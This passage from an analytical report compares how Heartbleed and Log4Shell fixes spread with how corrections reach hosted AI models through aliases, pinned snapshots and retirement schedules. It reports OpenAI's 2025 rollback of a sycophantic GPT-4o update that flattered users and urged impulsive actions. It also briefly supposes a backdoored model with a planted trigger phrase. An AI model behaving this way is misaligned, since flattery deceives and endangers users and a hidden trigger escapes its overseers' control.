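| April 2014 | Knownsec | HTTPS addresses | 1,772,058 |
| 24 April 2014 | Durumeric and colleagues | HTTPS hosts, full scan | 588,686 |
| May 2014 | Graham | HTTPS addresses | 318,239 |
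| June 2014 | Graham | HTTPS addresses | 309,197 |
| April 2015 | Knownsec | HTTPS addresses | 199,495 |
| 22 January 2017 | Shodan | internet-connected systems | nearly 200,000 |
| 30 January 2017 | Shodan | internet-connected systems | about 180,000 |
| November 2020 | Shodan | internet-connected systems | 204,878 |
| 2023 | Shodan | internet-connected systems | 190,446 |

The first two rows are for the same day and differ by a factor of three. Graham got answers from 28.6 million machines, about as many HTTPS hosts as the Michigan team's tally implies for the following week, so coverage doesn't explain the difference. Knownsec's count is much closer to Michigan's, so Graham's is probably too low, perhaps because servers blocked his probes or his tests timed out. The Michigan numbers don't fit together perfectly either. The 2.6% share sampled on 23 April works out at nearly 900,000 vulnerable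 hosts when scaled the same way as the 2.0 million, but the full scan a day later found a third fewer.

Graham thought his May figures were "a little strange". Only 22 million systems answered, and he suspected that some networks had detected his scan and blocked it. His count of vulnerable systems fell by 48%, but the share of answering systems that were vulnerable fell by only a third. If as many systems had answered as in April, with the same share vulnerable as in May, he would have counted about 413,000.

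From May to June his count fell by another 9,000, or 3%. Constantin (2014) concluded from this that patching had almost stopped. That is probably right, since the Michigan curve had also flattened. But a 3% change is weak evidence when the number of systems in the series had just fallen by six million between scans.

Knownsec's two scans are the best guide to the first year because the company used the same method both times. The number of vulnerable HTTPS servers fell by 89%, but the number of vulnerable mail servers on the port for sending encrypted mail fell by only 66%. Repair rates also varied widely by country, at 99% in Japan and 60% in mainland China. Knownsec describes all these declines as repair, although the counts can't distinguish patched machines from those that had gone offline.

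Combining counts from different scanners would seriously overstate the share of addresses that stayed vulnerable in the long term. In Knownsec's scans, the number of vulnerable HTTPS addresses after a year was 11% of its early level. Dividing Shodan's count of 200,000 by Graham's 615,268 gives 33%, three times as much, and most of the difference comes from Graham's low starting count.

Shodan's series is too noisy to show a trend after 2017. *180,000 servers still vulnerable to Heartbleed* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) reports that Shodan's count dropped by roughly a tenth in eight days that January. Nearly four years later, the count was higher again. These totals don't distinguish old machines that stayed vulnerable from newly exposed ones. CERT.at's daily scans had a related problem. CERT.at did not update its list of addresses every day, so servers dropped out of the count when they changed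 address, and the count jumped each time the list was refreshed.

The latest available count, from 2023, is 190,446 machines, a figure that the security company Rezilion took from Shodan and My TechDecisions reported. Some of those machines may be honeypots, decoys that researchers leave exposed to watch attackers. The Stack's *15 million exposed to known exploited vulnerabilities* raised this possibility about old flaws in general. The 2020 count has slightly better support. Kopriva (2020), in *Heartbleed, BlueKeep and other vulnerabilities that didn't disappear*, checked a small subset of Shodan's detections by hand, and most of them held up, though he does not specify how many were for Heartbleed. He later cautioned, in *Passive detection of internet-connected systems affected by vulnerabilities* (2023), that most of Shodan's checks rely on version numbers and other indirect signs. It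 seems safe to conclude that about 200,000 systems, and not many more, were still vulnerable six to nine years after the fix.

### Patched but not repaired

Installing the new OpenSSL stopped the leak but didn't secure data that had already leaked. A website proves its identity with a certificate and a matching private key that only the site should have. Heartbleed could expose that key without leaving a trace, and anyone who had copied it could still impersonate the site after the patch. A careful operator therefore had to patch, then get a new certificate with a new key and revoke the old certificate so that browsers would stop accepting it.

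Durumeric and colleagues found that 73% of the popular sites that were vulnerable on 9 April had patched a month later, but only 10.1% had replaced their certificates. Of the sites that replaced them, 14% reused the old private key, which made the new certificate useless as protection against anyone who had stolen that key, and only 19% revoked the old certificate. At most 2% of the original group had therefore patched, switched to a certificate with a new key and revoked the old one within a month.

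These were the slower sites, since the most diligent operators had patched before the first scan. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, included the prompt ones by working out which servers had been vulnerable in the past. The results were better but still poor. After three weeks, owners had replaced about 27% of the certificates at risk and revoked fewer than 13%. Revocations also fell sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement, a sign that people had to do this work by hand.

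Revocation also cost money. Browsers download lists of revoked certificates, and Cloudflare estimated that the extra network traffic from revoking all its customers' certificates would cost about $400,000 a month. StartCom, a company that issued certificates, kept charging its customers for each revocation.

The share of sites still flawed depends heavily on what counts as repair. A month after disclosure, 27% of the sites vulnerable on 9 April were still flawed if repair means installing the patch, and 91% if it means having a new key.

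An older flaw in the same library helps to explain why so many people stopped halfway. In 2008 researchers discovered that the version of OpenSSL in Debian, a Linux operating system, had been generating keys with so little randomness that an attacker could list all of the few hundred thousand possible keys. Durumeric and colleagues compared the recovery from Heartbleed with the recovery from the Debian flaw, using earlier daily scans of the latter. They grouped servers that shared a certificate, assuming that one owner controlled them, and began both curves 8.7 days after disclosure.

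On that measure, owners patched Heartbleed somewhat faster than Debian's users replaced their weak keys, but they replaced their certificates more slowly. The team speculates that this is because a weak Debian key was certainly compromised, while a key exposed to Heartbleed was compromised only if an attacker had obtained it before the server was patched. The comparison isn't enough to confirm this, because the events were six years apart, Heartbleed had far more publicity, and the curves leave out the first week, when the quickest owners acted. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that people will put off a burdensome second step when they can't tell whether they need it.

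## What Log4Shell showed about libraries inside other libraries

Log4Shell was harder to remove than Heartbleed because most software that contained Log4j got it through another package. The developers of that software usually waited for the package's maintainers to update it, and those maintainers were often waiting for someone else to update another package.

### How deep Log4j was

A week after disclosure, Google (2021) counted 35,863 packages in Maven Central that depended on Log4j. Only about 7,000 used it directly. Log4j was more than one level down the dependency chain in more than 80% of the packages, five levels down in a majority, and nine levels down in a few.

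This count was too high, but it is the source of the often-repeated statistic that Log4j's flaws affected over 8% of Maven Central. Google had included packages that used either of two parts of Log4j, and only one, log4j-core, turned out to have the flaw. The corrected total was a little over 17,000 packages, or about 4%. The depth figures come from the larger count, so the proportions for log4j-core alone may differ somewhat.

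Even 4% is a lot, since Google estimated that the average published flaw affects 2% of the repository and the median flaw less than 0.1%. Packages commonly inherit flaws from their dependencies, though. In a sample of about four million package releases, *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* found that 1% had a known flaw in their own code and another 47% had one only in their dependencies.

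### A three-layer example

Suppose a payroll program uses a reporting library, the reporting library uses a database connector, and the connector uses Log4j. Each requires an exact version of the component it uses. When a fixed Log4j comes out, the connector's maintainers can adopt it at once, but the reporting library's maintainers must wait for a new connector, and the payroll developers must wait for a new reporting library. If each group takes 40 days once its turn comes, the fix reaches the payroll program on day 120. The program's customers then have to install it.

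In practice, some maintainers take a day to update and others take a year. Suppose that in every layer, a maintainer who can update but hasn't yet has the same chance of doing so each day, and that half update within 90 days of being able to. With x = 0.693t/90, the share of packages still flawed on day t is exp(−x) in the first layer, exp(−x)(1 + x) in the second and exp(−x)(1 + x + x²/2) in the third.

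| Layer | Half repaired by | Still flawed on day 90 | Still flawed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | day 90 | 50% | 6% |
| Reporting libraries | day 218 | 85% | 23% |
| Payroll programs | day 347 | 97% | 47% |

The effect of abandoned packages compounds in the same way. If one maintainer in ten never updates, only 73% (0.9³) of the payroll programs will ever get the fix through this chain.

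The measured delays also grow with depth. Przymus and colleagues found that the median time to repair was 65 days for the flawed library itself, 140 days for its direct dependents, 334 days one level further down and 676 days at the fifth level. Each level added about six months on average. Yet the typical gap between a package's last flawed release and its first clean one was about 40 days at every level of dependent, so maintainers deep in the chain were no slower at that step. The researchers conclude that the delays accumulate. The 40-day gap is much shorter than the six months added per level, probably because it excludes the time when a package kept publishing flawed versions.

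The payroll developers could get around the queue. Maven, the tool that fetches a Java program's dependencies, lets developers choose the version of a transitive dependency themselves, overriding the choice made further down. This may be one reason the real Log4Shell curve fell fastest at the start, whereas the payroll programs in the table barely improve for three months. But the developers have to know that Log4j is there, and the override works only in their own project, so anyone who builds on that project has to set it again.

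### Four fixes in eighteen days

The first three fixes for Log4Shell were incomplete. The descriptions below come from the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities*.

| Version | Released in December 2021 | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 10th | Run code on programs with certain non-default logging settings |
| 2.16.0 | 13th | Crash programs with certain non-default logging settings |
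| 2.17.0 | by the 18th | Run code, if the attacker could already edit the logging configuration |
| 2.17.1 | 28th | None of the above |

The foundation at first rated the gap in 2.15.0 at 3.7 out of 10 because it appeared to allow only a crash, then raised the rating to 9.0 after researchers found ways to run code through it. The foundation also withdrew its early advice that administrators who couldn't upgrade immediately could switch off the dangerous feature with a setting, because the setting left other routes to the feature open.

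An incomplete fix does more damage in a chain. If the connector's maintainers adopted 2.15.0 on the day it came out, they passed a still-flawed version to everyone downstream, and each layer then had to update again. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the extra flaws contributed to confusion and "patching fatigue", but the fatigue doesn't seem to have stopped people who had already started patching. Stephen Magill, an executive at Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, examined Maven Central's download records for his 2022 talk *What does log4j teach us about the software supply chain?* He reported that most of those who took the first fix moved on to the later ones, even though the later flaws affected fewer programs.

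The sequence also makes the statistics harder to compare. Google counted a package as fixed only if it had reached 2.16.0 or dropped Log4j. SoS-VO's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software* reports a download figure in which 2.15.0 counted as safe.

### Tracing Log4j through Maven Central

The figures behind the Weibull fit, 65% of libraries still affected after three months and a half-life of 308 days, come from *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem*. Zhang and colleagues mapped 541,753 libraries, with nearly 12 million versions and about 83 million dependency links. They traced everything that depended on the vulnerable versions of log4j-core, up to ten levels away. At each step they applied Maven's rules for choosing versions, and they excluded a library if its developers had removed Log4j from its dependencies or overridden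 it with a fixed version. To test the method, they had Maven list the dependencies of 1,000 library versions marked as affected, and found that 12 had been marked by mistake.

Google's corrected count found that 25% of affected packages had a fixed version by 19 December, ten days after disclosure. The Weibull curve predicts 17% by then. The two teams defined an affected package slightly differently, but the first maintainers may well have released fixes faster than the curve predicts.

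Libraries that used Log4j directly were repaired fastest, and those that reached it through more layers of other libraries were repaired more slowly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers further from Log4j are less likely to know about the flaw and less likely to have a program that runs the flawed code. The team didn't test whether each library could trigger the flaw, because doing so for the whole repository would have taken too many resources. Some of the slowest repairs were therefore probably to copies that nobody could have attacked. The curve is a good measure of how long flawed code stayed in place, but it overstates how long people were in danger.

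Developers also kept publishing new versions that contained the flaw. The number peaked at 361 when Log4Shell became public and fell quickly, but a few were still appearing 15 months later. Of these new flawed versions, 94% included Log4j indirectly, through another library.

The team also searched the dependencies of 9,220 GitHub projects to see whether finished programs did better than libraries. Of the 973 that used log4j-core, 392 (40%) still had a vulnerable version after about 15 months. None of the 392 had published a vulnerable version to Maven Central, so they are not among the libraries on the curve.

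The researchers also looked at who had blocked the fix. For every flaw in their dataset, they followed each path from the flawed library towards the end user and blamed the first party that had failed to pass on a fix. They blamed direct dependents on 35% of the paths, and all the later intermediate layers combined on 37%. This probably exaggerates the role of direct dependents, because the method counts only the first failure. If the connector's maintainers did nothing, it can't show whether the reporting library's maintainers would have done nothing too. Still, a direct dependent that doesn't update delays the fix for everyone further along the path, so its maintainers are the ones to contact first.

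### Exact version numbers

A fix could have reached programs much faster if packages had declared their dependencies differently. In Maven, 99% of declarations name a single version, such as Log4j 2.14.1, and Maven keeps fetching that version until someone edits the declaration or overrides it. In npm, the equivalent system for JavaScript, developers commonly declare a range, such as any release from 2.14.1 up to the next major version. npm then fetches the newest release in that range at each build. If every package had declared a range, the payroll program would have picked up the fixed Log4j at its next build, even if the maintainers of the connector and the reporting library had done nothing.

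The few Maven developers who use version ranges seem to benefit. Zhang and colleagues looked at nearly 30,000 ranges that covered a library with a known flaw, and in 90% of them the newest version allowed was no longer vulnerable. But these developers chose an unusual setting, so they may differ from others in ways that help, such as maintaining their projects more actively.

But developers have a good reason to name exact versions, because a new release can break a program that depends on it. Java libraries often make breaking changes in releases whose version numbers are supposed to mean that nothing will break. Almost all the version ranges that avoided a flaw had no upper limit, so they would also have let in a breaking release. Google points out that a new release can also bring new flaws. A customer who pins a model snapshot makes much the same trade, giving up automatic fixes to avoid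 changes that could break their software.

### What the downloads show

Since the first weeks after Log4Shell was disclosed, Sonatype has published the share of Log4j downloads that are vulnerable versions. The earliest figure is in its press release *Critical Log4j Vulnerability Still Being Downloaded 40% of the Time* (2022). The release's contents place it in December 2021, a year before its printed date.

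| Period | Vulnerable share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 22 December 2021 | 40% | Sonatype |
| 31 January 2022 | under 30% | Magill |
| 4 February to 10 March 2022 | 41% | SoS-VO |
| A few months in 2022 | about 35% | Magill |
| One day, about a year after disclosure | 25% | Cloud Wars |
| The whole of 2025 | 13% | Sonatype |

The figures for early 2022 don't agree well. The lowest, for 31 January, reflected a one-day spike in safe downloads, and Magill noted that the share can shift when organisations change their automated builds. The long-term fall is clear, but it may have stopped, since the share was also 13% in the Sonatype figure that SC Media had reported about a year earlier.

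The share of Log4j downloads that were vulnerable fell mainly because people were downloading far more safe copies. According to Cloud Wars, people had downloaded Log4j more than 130 million times in roughly the first year, and 34% of those downloads, or about 44 million, were vulnerable. In 2025, people still downloaded about 40 million vulnerable copies.

Most vulnerable downloads probably come from build systems assembling programs, so they are evidence that flawed copies are still being made, but not that anyone used the programs or that an attacker could reach the flaw in them. Sonatype acknowledges that downloads "are events, not installs or unique apps".

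Sonatype also sells tools that find and block vulnerable components, and its article on the 2025 figures ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. It has an interest in making the problem look large, and it holds the download records, so outsiders can't easily check the figures. This doesn't suggest that the 13% is wrong, but it is a reason to be careful about the article's claim that every such download is an unnecessary risk, since some of the programs involved probably never expose the flaw.

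### Whether Log4Shell was typical

Most Java flaws last longer than Log4Shell did. Of the 1,861 flaws that Zhang and colleagues studied, 18% affected fewer than half of their downstream libraries by the time the flaws were published, usually because people had already upgraded for other reasons. Another 23%, including Log4Shell, fell below half between publication and April 2023, when the data end. The remaining 59% still affected more than half. Only about 9% had disappeared from the latest versions of all downstream libraries, and 39% still appeared in new releases in the final month.

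The 59% includes flaws published shortly before the data end, which had little time to become less common, so the share for flaws more than a year or two old must be lower. The distribution hardly changed when the researchers left out flaws that affected fewer than 100 versions, so very small cases don't explain the result.

In December 2021, Google looked at all the critical flaws previously disclosed in Maven packages and found that 48% of the affected packages had been fixed. Many of those flaws had been public for years. Fixes for Log4Shell reached about the same share of affected packages in ten months.

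Less famous libraries can have a much higher share of vulnerable downloads. Sonatype reports that 58% of 2025 downloads of JDOM2, a library for reading XML files, were of a version with a flaw that its maintainers had fixed in 2021. For version 2.6 of Commons Lang, a set of general-purpose Java tools, the vulnerable share was 99.88% in the months after the fix. Only the incompatible 3.x line has the fix, so developers using 2.6 have to rewrite part of their code to get it. Sonatype picked these libraries because their figures were bad, so the figures don't show how slow repair usually is.

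### Late fixes and late adoption

A project can stay flawed because the maintainers of a library it uses haven't released a fix, or because the project hasn't adopted a fix that is available. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured both delays for flaws in Java libraries. Of the 832 flaws it started with, the researchers could date every step for 593. In 82% of these, the fixed release came out before the flaw appeared in the US vulnerability database, which the researchers treated as its disclosure. In the other 18%, users had to wait between a few days and more than four months after disclosure for a fixed release. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (Yang-Smith and Abdellatif, 2025) found almost the same proportion, with 81.6% of 3,362 flaws patched before publication.

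Most of the delay is therefore downstream. Of the 1,677 adoptions that Hasan and colleagues could date, 85% came after disclosure, and half of those came more than 88 days after it. Yang-Smith and Abdellatif studied direct dependents and found more early adoption, with about a third switching before publication. Those that switched after publication took a median of 151 days if the patch was ready before publication and 249 days if it came later.

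These figures leave out projects that never upgraded, so 88 days is too short an estimate for all exposed projects. Hasan and colleagues identified 44,450 pairings of a flaw with a project exposed to it, but had an adoption date for only 4% of them. Some projects in the other pairings may have upgraded without leaving a usable date.

The study also distinguishes open fixes from silent ones, in which maintainers correct the code without any public sign that the change concerns security. About 43% of the 832 flaws had silent fixes. Maintainers do this to keep attackers from learning of a flaw before users can upgrade, as attackers may have done from Log4j's public correction, but users then see no reason to hurry. Among fixes released before disclosure, 23% of the dated adoptions of open fixes happened before disclosure, compared with 12% for silent fixes.

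Hasan and colleagues found little sign of a rush to upgrade after the flaw became public. They read a sample of 171 update proposals and related discussions in downstream projects, and only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. In the two most common sequences, developers opened the proposal a median of 105 days and 58 days after disclosure, then usually accepted it within a week. Evidently most of these projects were doing routine maintenance that happened to remove a flaw. Announcing the fix for an obscure flaw may therefore achieve less than hoped, because few downstream developers follow such announcements.

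For Log4Shell, by contrast, Magill's chart of GitHub changes that mention the flaw shows a burst on the day of disclosure. This many people reacted because governments and newspapers were telling them to.

### Choosing a precedent

Heartbleed is a better guide than Log4Shell when whoever runs a copy can replace it directly, as a company can if it runs an unmodified open-weight model and the maker has published a corrected one. Attentive operators can act quickly, as those running popular websites did after Heartbleed, but others can take much longer, as happened with abandoned devices.

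Log4Shell is the better guide when other people have built on the flawed component and must rebuild before their own users are safe. This applies to derivatives of a model and to products built on those derivatives. A product built directly on the flawed model should be fixed at the faster rate seen among Log4j's direct users, and each further layer should add a delay. Neither precedent is much help with a model that the provider hosts, since the provider can replace the flawed copy itself.

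Publicity should also affect the choice. Researchers have detailed curves for Heartbleed and Log4Shell because the flaws were famous, but that fame also made people patch. A curve from either is probably optimistic for a flaw that gets a paragraph in a changelog. Two features of Log4Shell would have slowed its decline. It was buried unusually deep, and it became public a day before the fix, so nobody had upgraded by accident beforehand. It still fell to half sooner than most of the flaws in the Maven data, which suggests that the attention mattered more.

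A flaw in a widely used model could easily spread as far as Log4Shell did without becoming well known. In the data of Hasan and colleagues, nine of the 832 flaws accounted for 39% of exposed pairings, while the median flaw reached only nine projects. An estimate should account for reach and publicity separately. For a little-known flaw in a model that others have built on, 308 days should be near the bottom of the range for the half-life, and the range should allow for half the downstream copies never being repaired.

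## Models the provider hosts: central fixes, pinned snapshots and retirement dates

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for millions of people without their installing anything. But the repair doesn't reach customers on a pinned snapshot, so for them a flaw usually lasts until they switch versions or the provider retires the snapshot.

### What a provider can change

| Action | Customers on an alias | Customers on a pinned snapshot |
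|---|---|---|
| Point the alias to a corrected version | Get the correction | Keep the flaw |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Lose the flaw, if the earlier version didn't have it | Keep the flaw |
| Filter requests and answers | Get some protection | Get some protection |
| Redirect the version's name to another model | Get the other model, if their alias still points to that version | Get the other model and lose the version they chose |
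| Shut the version down | Notice nothing if their alias has already moved on | Get error messages |

Filtering is the only one of these measures that protects pinned customers without taking their version away. How well it works depends on the flaw. If outsiders have planted a hidden trigger phrase in a model, the provider can block requests containing the phrase as soon as somebody reports it. A model that explains poisons when the request looks like a chemistry exam is harder to filter, because an exam question can be written in so many ways. Filtering would hardly help with a model that is too agreeable. In every case the flaw remains in the weights, and a request that gets past the filter can still trigger it.

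Google has repeatedly redirected requests for one Gemini version to a newer one. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, it announced that requests for that model now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Versions with a date in their name can be redirected too. In May 2025, Google pointed "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25", a preview version it had released in April, to a newer model. A customer who thinks they have pinned a Gemini version may therefore have something closer to an alias.

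An alias may, however, cover only one generation of a model and stop working when that generation is retired. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the alias "claude-sonnet-4-5" stopped working on 30 November 2026, together with the dated version behind it. Customers who used it had to switch to Claude Sonnet 5.5 or another model themselves.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawal of a faulty update in April 2025 shows how fast a central fix can be. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began sending a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

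By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

So OpenAI removed the flaw about two days after recognising it, from a product that 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Owners of popular websites also fixed at least half of the sites affected by Heartbleed within about two days, but some of the others were still vulnerable months later. OpenAI's rollback removed the flaw for all ChatGPT users because they didn't have to do anything themselves.

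The rollback was quick partly because the update had introduced the fault, so OpenAI could safely return to the previous version. If the flaw had come from the original training data, earlier versions would probably have had it too, and OpenAI would have needed to train and test a correction. The rollback also removed the update's other changes, which were meant to improve the model's use of memory and recent data.

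A provider can't start a central fix until somebody notices the flaw. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version, so it went ahead. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision. Anyone who chats with the model for long enough can see sycophancy, but a hidden trigger could go unnoticed for much longer, and until then the ability to fix it in two days would be no use.

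### Why customers stay on a flawed version

Customers pin a version so that their product keeps behaving as it did when they tested it. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) advises them to change versions only through a controlled process. Researchers also pin versions, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that has changed.

Other customers probably pin a model version by accident. A programmer types a model's name into the code, the product works, and nobody looks at that line again. These customers miss corrections just as those who pin deliberately do, but without the benefit of careful testing.

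In either case, the flaw can last a long time. Counting from the date in each model's name, the dated Claude models that Anthropic has retired lasted 12 to 25 months, and the dated text models that OpenAI has scheduled for shutdown will have lasted 12 to 30 months.

Providers don't normally set retirement dates with flaws in mind. Anthropic, for example, retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. Unless the provider intervenes, a flaw discovered early in a snapshot's life could therefore survive a year or more longer after discovery than one discovered late, regardless of severity.

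### How much notice providers give

Providers call the announcement of a model's retirement a deprecation. The model still works during the notice period, which runs from that announcement to the shutdown date.

| Provider | Usual minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
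| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews; no fixed minimum for other models, but an earliest shutdown date | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 2 November to 1 December 2026 |

OpenAI makes an exception to its minimum periods when "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", so it could withdraw a dangerously flawed model at once. Anthropic states no such exception to its 60 days, although it would presumably act if a flaw were bad enough. It also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each active model. For Claude Fable 5.2 that date is 9 November 2027, so on the ordinary schedule a flaw discovered in early December 2026 could remain in the active model for at least 11 months.

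These terms change. In autumn 2024, Anthropic promised in *Model Deprecations* to give at least six months' notice for most models and to keep each new model available for at least a year. It gave about six months' notice when it announced the retirement of Claude Opus 3 in June 2025, but only 76 days' notice for Claude Sonnet 3.5 that August.

Providers also sometimes give less notice than their policies suggest. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although both look like generally available models. A customer on the OpenAI community forum complained that this was "without required notice".

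Google's practice is the least predictable of the three. A discussion on its developer forum, *Vertex AI generative models return 404 NOT_FOUND*, quotes a promise of at least two weeks' notice for preview models, but in February 2026 Google announced the shutdown of Gemini 3 Pro Preview only 11 days ahead. In September it told users that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro about six weeks later and gave customers 29 days before redirecting their requests.

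### One model, several shutdown dates

Many customers get access to a model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google rather than from its developer, and some of these cloud companies set their own retirement dates. Anthropic's dates apply only to the platforms it operates itself. Amazon sets the dates for Claude on Bedrock, and Google sets them for the version it manages, so they can differ from Anthropic's.

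Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, also publishes its own retirement timetable. The tracking page *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* lists Microsoft's retirement dates for GPT-4o as 31 March 2026 for standard deployments and 1 October for other kinds, both before OpenAI's own date in January 2027. Smaller resellers may have less control over their dates. DigitalOcean, for example, has standard retirement periods but may adjust them to fit the schedules of providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

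OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions of a model on the same day as the model itself, while Microsoft retires them on a different schedule from the base model.

A provider may retire the same model from its own products on different dates. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it available to developers (OpenAI, 2026). It had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT once before, when it released GPT-5, and brought it back after some paying users asked for more time. A retirement date is therefore a good guide to when use will end on one platform, but the flaw survives until every platform has withdrawn the model.

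### What happened when models were retired

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how developers react to these shutdowns by searching GitHub for commits (recorded changes to a project's code) whose descriptions mentioned moving away from a retired model. The search covered January 2024 to September 2026 and returned 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects. Kim could match 5,139 of these commits to an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those concerned models or services that the provider had already shut down.

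This automatic matching makes mistakes, so two researchers independently checked a sample of 300 matched commits. They agreed on most questions, but judged only 62% of the commits to be real migrations. Many of the others only updated a list of available models. False matches were more common among commits made before a shutdown, so Kim adjusted his figures. This raised his estimate of the share of migrations that came after the shutdown date from 72% to 82%, with a margin of error of two or three percentage points.

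Of the late migrations, only 9% came within a week of the shutdown and 27% within a month, while 45% took more than three months.

Most of these changes were easy. In 94% of cases developers had to edit source code, which Kim takes as evidence that they had hard-coded the model's name instead of keeping it in a settings file. Even so, the typical migration changed two files and added 14 lines. Fine-tuned applications were the main exception. They needed nearly 700 lines because developers had to fine-tune the replacement model too. The size of the job can't explain much of the delay, since developers of the simplest applications were late just as often as the rest.

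The usual signs of a well-run project didn't make much difference either. Projects with more than 100 stars were as late as projects with none, and so were projects with a layer of code designed to make switching models easy. Among 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, the late share was 73% both the first time and afterwards, though the later fixes came sooner after the shutdown.

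The 82% includes planned changes and tidying up as well as repairs to products that broke. The two researchers classified 40% of the real post-shutdown migrations as repairs to a product in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of anything breaking, and 14% as tidying up. If those proportions hold generally, about a third of all the migrations (40% of 82%) were repairs to products that had failed. Some of the other projects may not have been in use when the model was shut down, or may have stopped calling it earlier and cleaned up the code later.

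Still, many products broke. In the week after Anthropic shut down Claude Haiku 3, and again after Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, Kim found 25 times as many migrations as in a typical week before. Those surges are hard to explain unless many developers learned of the retirement from an error message.

### Who is missing from the figures

The most important gap in Kim's data is projects that never migrated, such as abandoned products. A commit search finds only projects whose developers made a change. Suppose 200 products used a model when its retirement was announced, and half of them never moved to another. If 18 of the 100 that did move were in time, which agrees with Kim's estimate, then only 9% of all the products moved in time. The share of products still using a model when it is retired may therefore be higher than 82%.

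A second gap has the opposite effect. Kim excluded commits made more than 30 days before the retirement announcement, so the data omit anyone who had already moved to a newer model because it was better or cheaper. There may have been many such people. The data cover the customers who were still using the old model when the provider announced its retirement, much as the figures for the August 2026 Lightning flaws covered the operators who had not upgraded in the previous 446 days.

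The search terms may also have favoured late migrations, because they included "model_not_found", an error that developers would normally see only after a shutdown. All the projects were public GitHub projects, and companies with paying customers might respond faster, though Kim's finding about popular projects gives no particular reason to expect it.

Finally, these developers faced a deadline, whereas a product keeps working if its owner ignores a warning about a flaw in its model. If most of these developers did nothing before a shutdown that was certain to affect them, even fewer would probably act on a warning about a flaw that might never affect them.

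### Whether longer notice helps

Kim regards notice length as the policy choice most clearly linked to whether products break. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and after adjustment, 89% of migrations from its models were late. Only about 13% were late for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a full year's notice. Kim estimates from a regression that multiplying the notice by 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters.

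The evidence looks weaker when the retirements are grouped by length of notice. The shares below come from Kim's unadjusted figures for individual retirements. They leave out Google because it doesn't publish announcement dates in the same way.

| Notice | Retirements | Migrations | After shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 114 days (all Anthropic) | 6 | 1,756 | 86% |
| 179 to 234 days (all OpenAI) | 5 | 369 | 78% |
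| 365 days (OpenAI's Assistants API) | 1 | 217 | 14% |

The second group had about three times as much notice as the first, but its late share was only eight percentage points lower. According to the regression, tripling the notice should have cut the late share from 86% to about 54%. Nearly all of the apparent effect of notice comes from the Assistants API.

The case is also unusual because the Assistants API was a service for building chat assistants rather than a model. Leaving it meant rewriting part of a program instead of changing a model name, and Kim acknowledges that this may have made developers plan ahead. A year's notice might work just as well for an ordinary model, but one retirement of a different kind of product is weak evidence that it would.

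Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash comes closest to a second test. Google published an earliest shutdown date about a year in advance and later postponed the shutdown. Before adjustment, 47% of the migrations were late. From February to July 2026, developers moved away at a steady 23 to 29 projects a week, with no rush before the shutdown and no surge of repairs after it. The long notice may have helped somewhat, or few of these projects may have depended heavily on the model. Kim could not tell which.

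### A curve that ends on a set date

A customer who hasn't moved off a retired model after a year has a product that returns errors, but the exposure is over because the flawed model no longer answers anyone's requests. A server that hadn't been patched for Heartbleed after a year still worked, and attackers could still read from it.

This changes how to draw the patch-adoption curve. Let T be the number of days from the disclosure of the flaw to the shutdown. Before day T the curve falls slowly, as customers leave for reasons of their own or because of the notice. On day T it drops to zero:

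S(t) = the share of customers who haven't yet moved, for t < T

S(t) = 0, for t ≥ T

The median migration in Kim's data came 39 days after the shutdown. For a software library, that delay would mean 39 more days with the flaw. For a hosted model, the curve has already dropped at the shutdown, so late migrations add nothing to the area under it. His results are therefore worrying for reliability, but much less so for how long a flaw would survive. They also suggest that the curve stays fairly high until the shutdown, which removes many of the remaining users.

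The drop may not be complete, because OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown date, and a reseller may keep the model running for longer. When a provider redirects requests to a new model instead of refusing them, the flaw persists if the new model shares it. None of this applies to an open-weight model that people run on their own machines, because its maker can't shut it down.

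### The price of a fast shutdown

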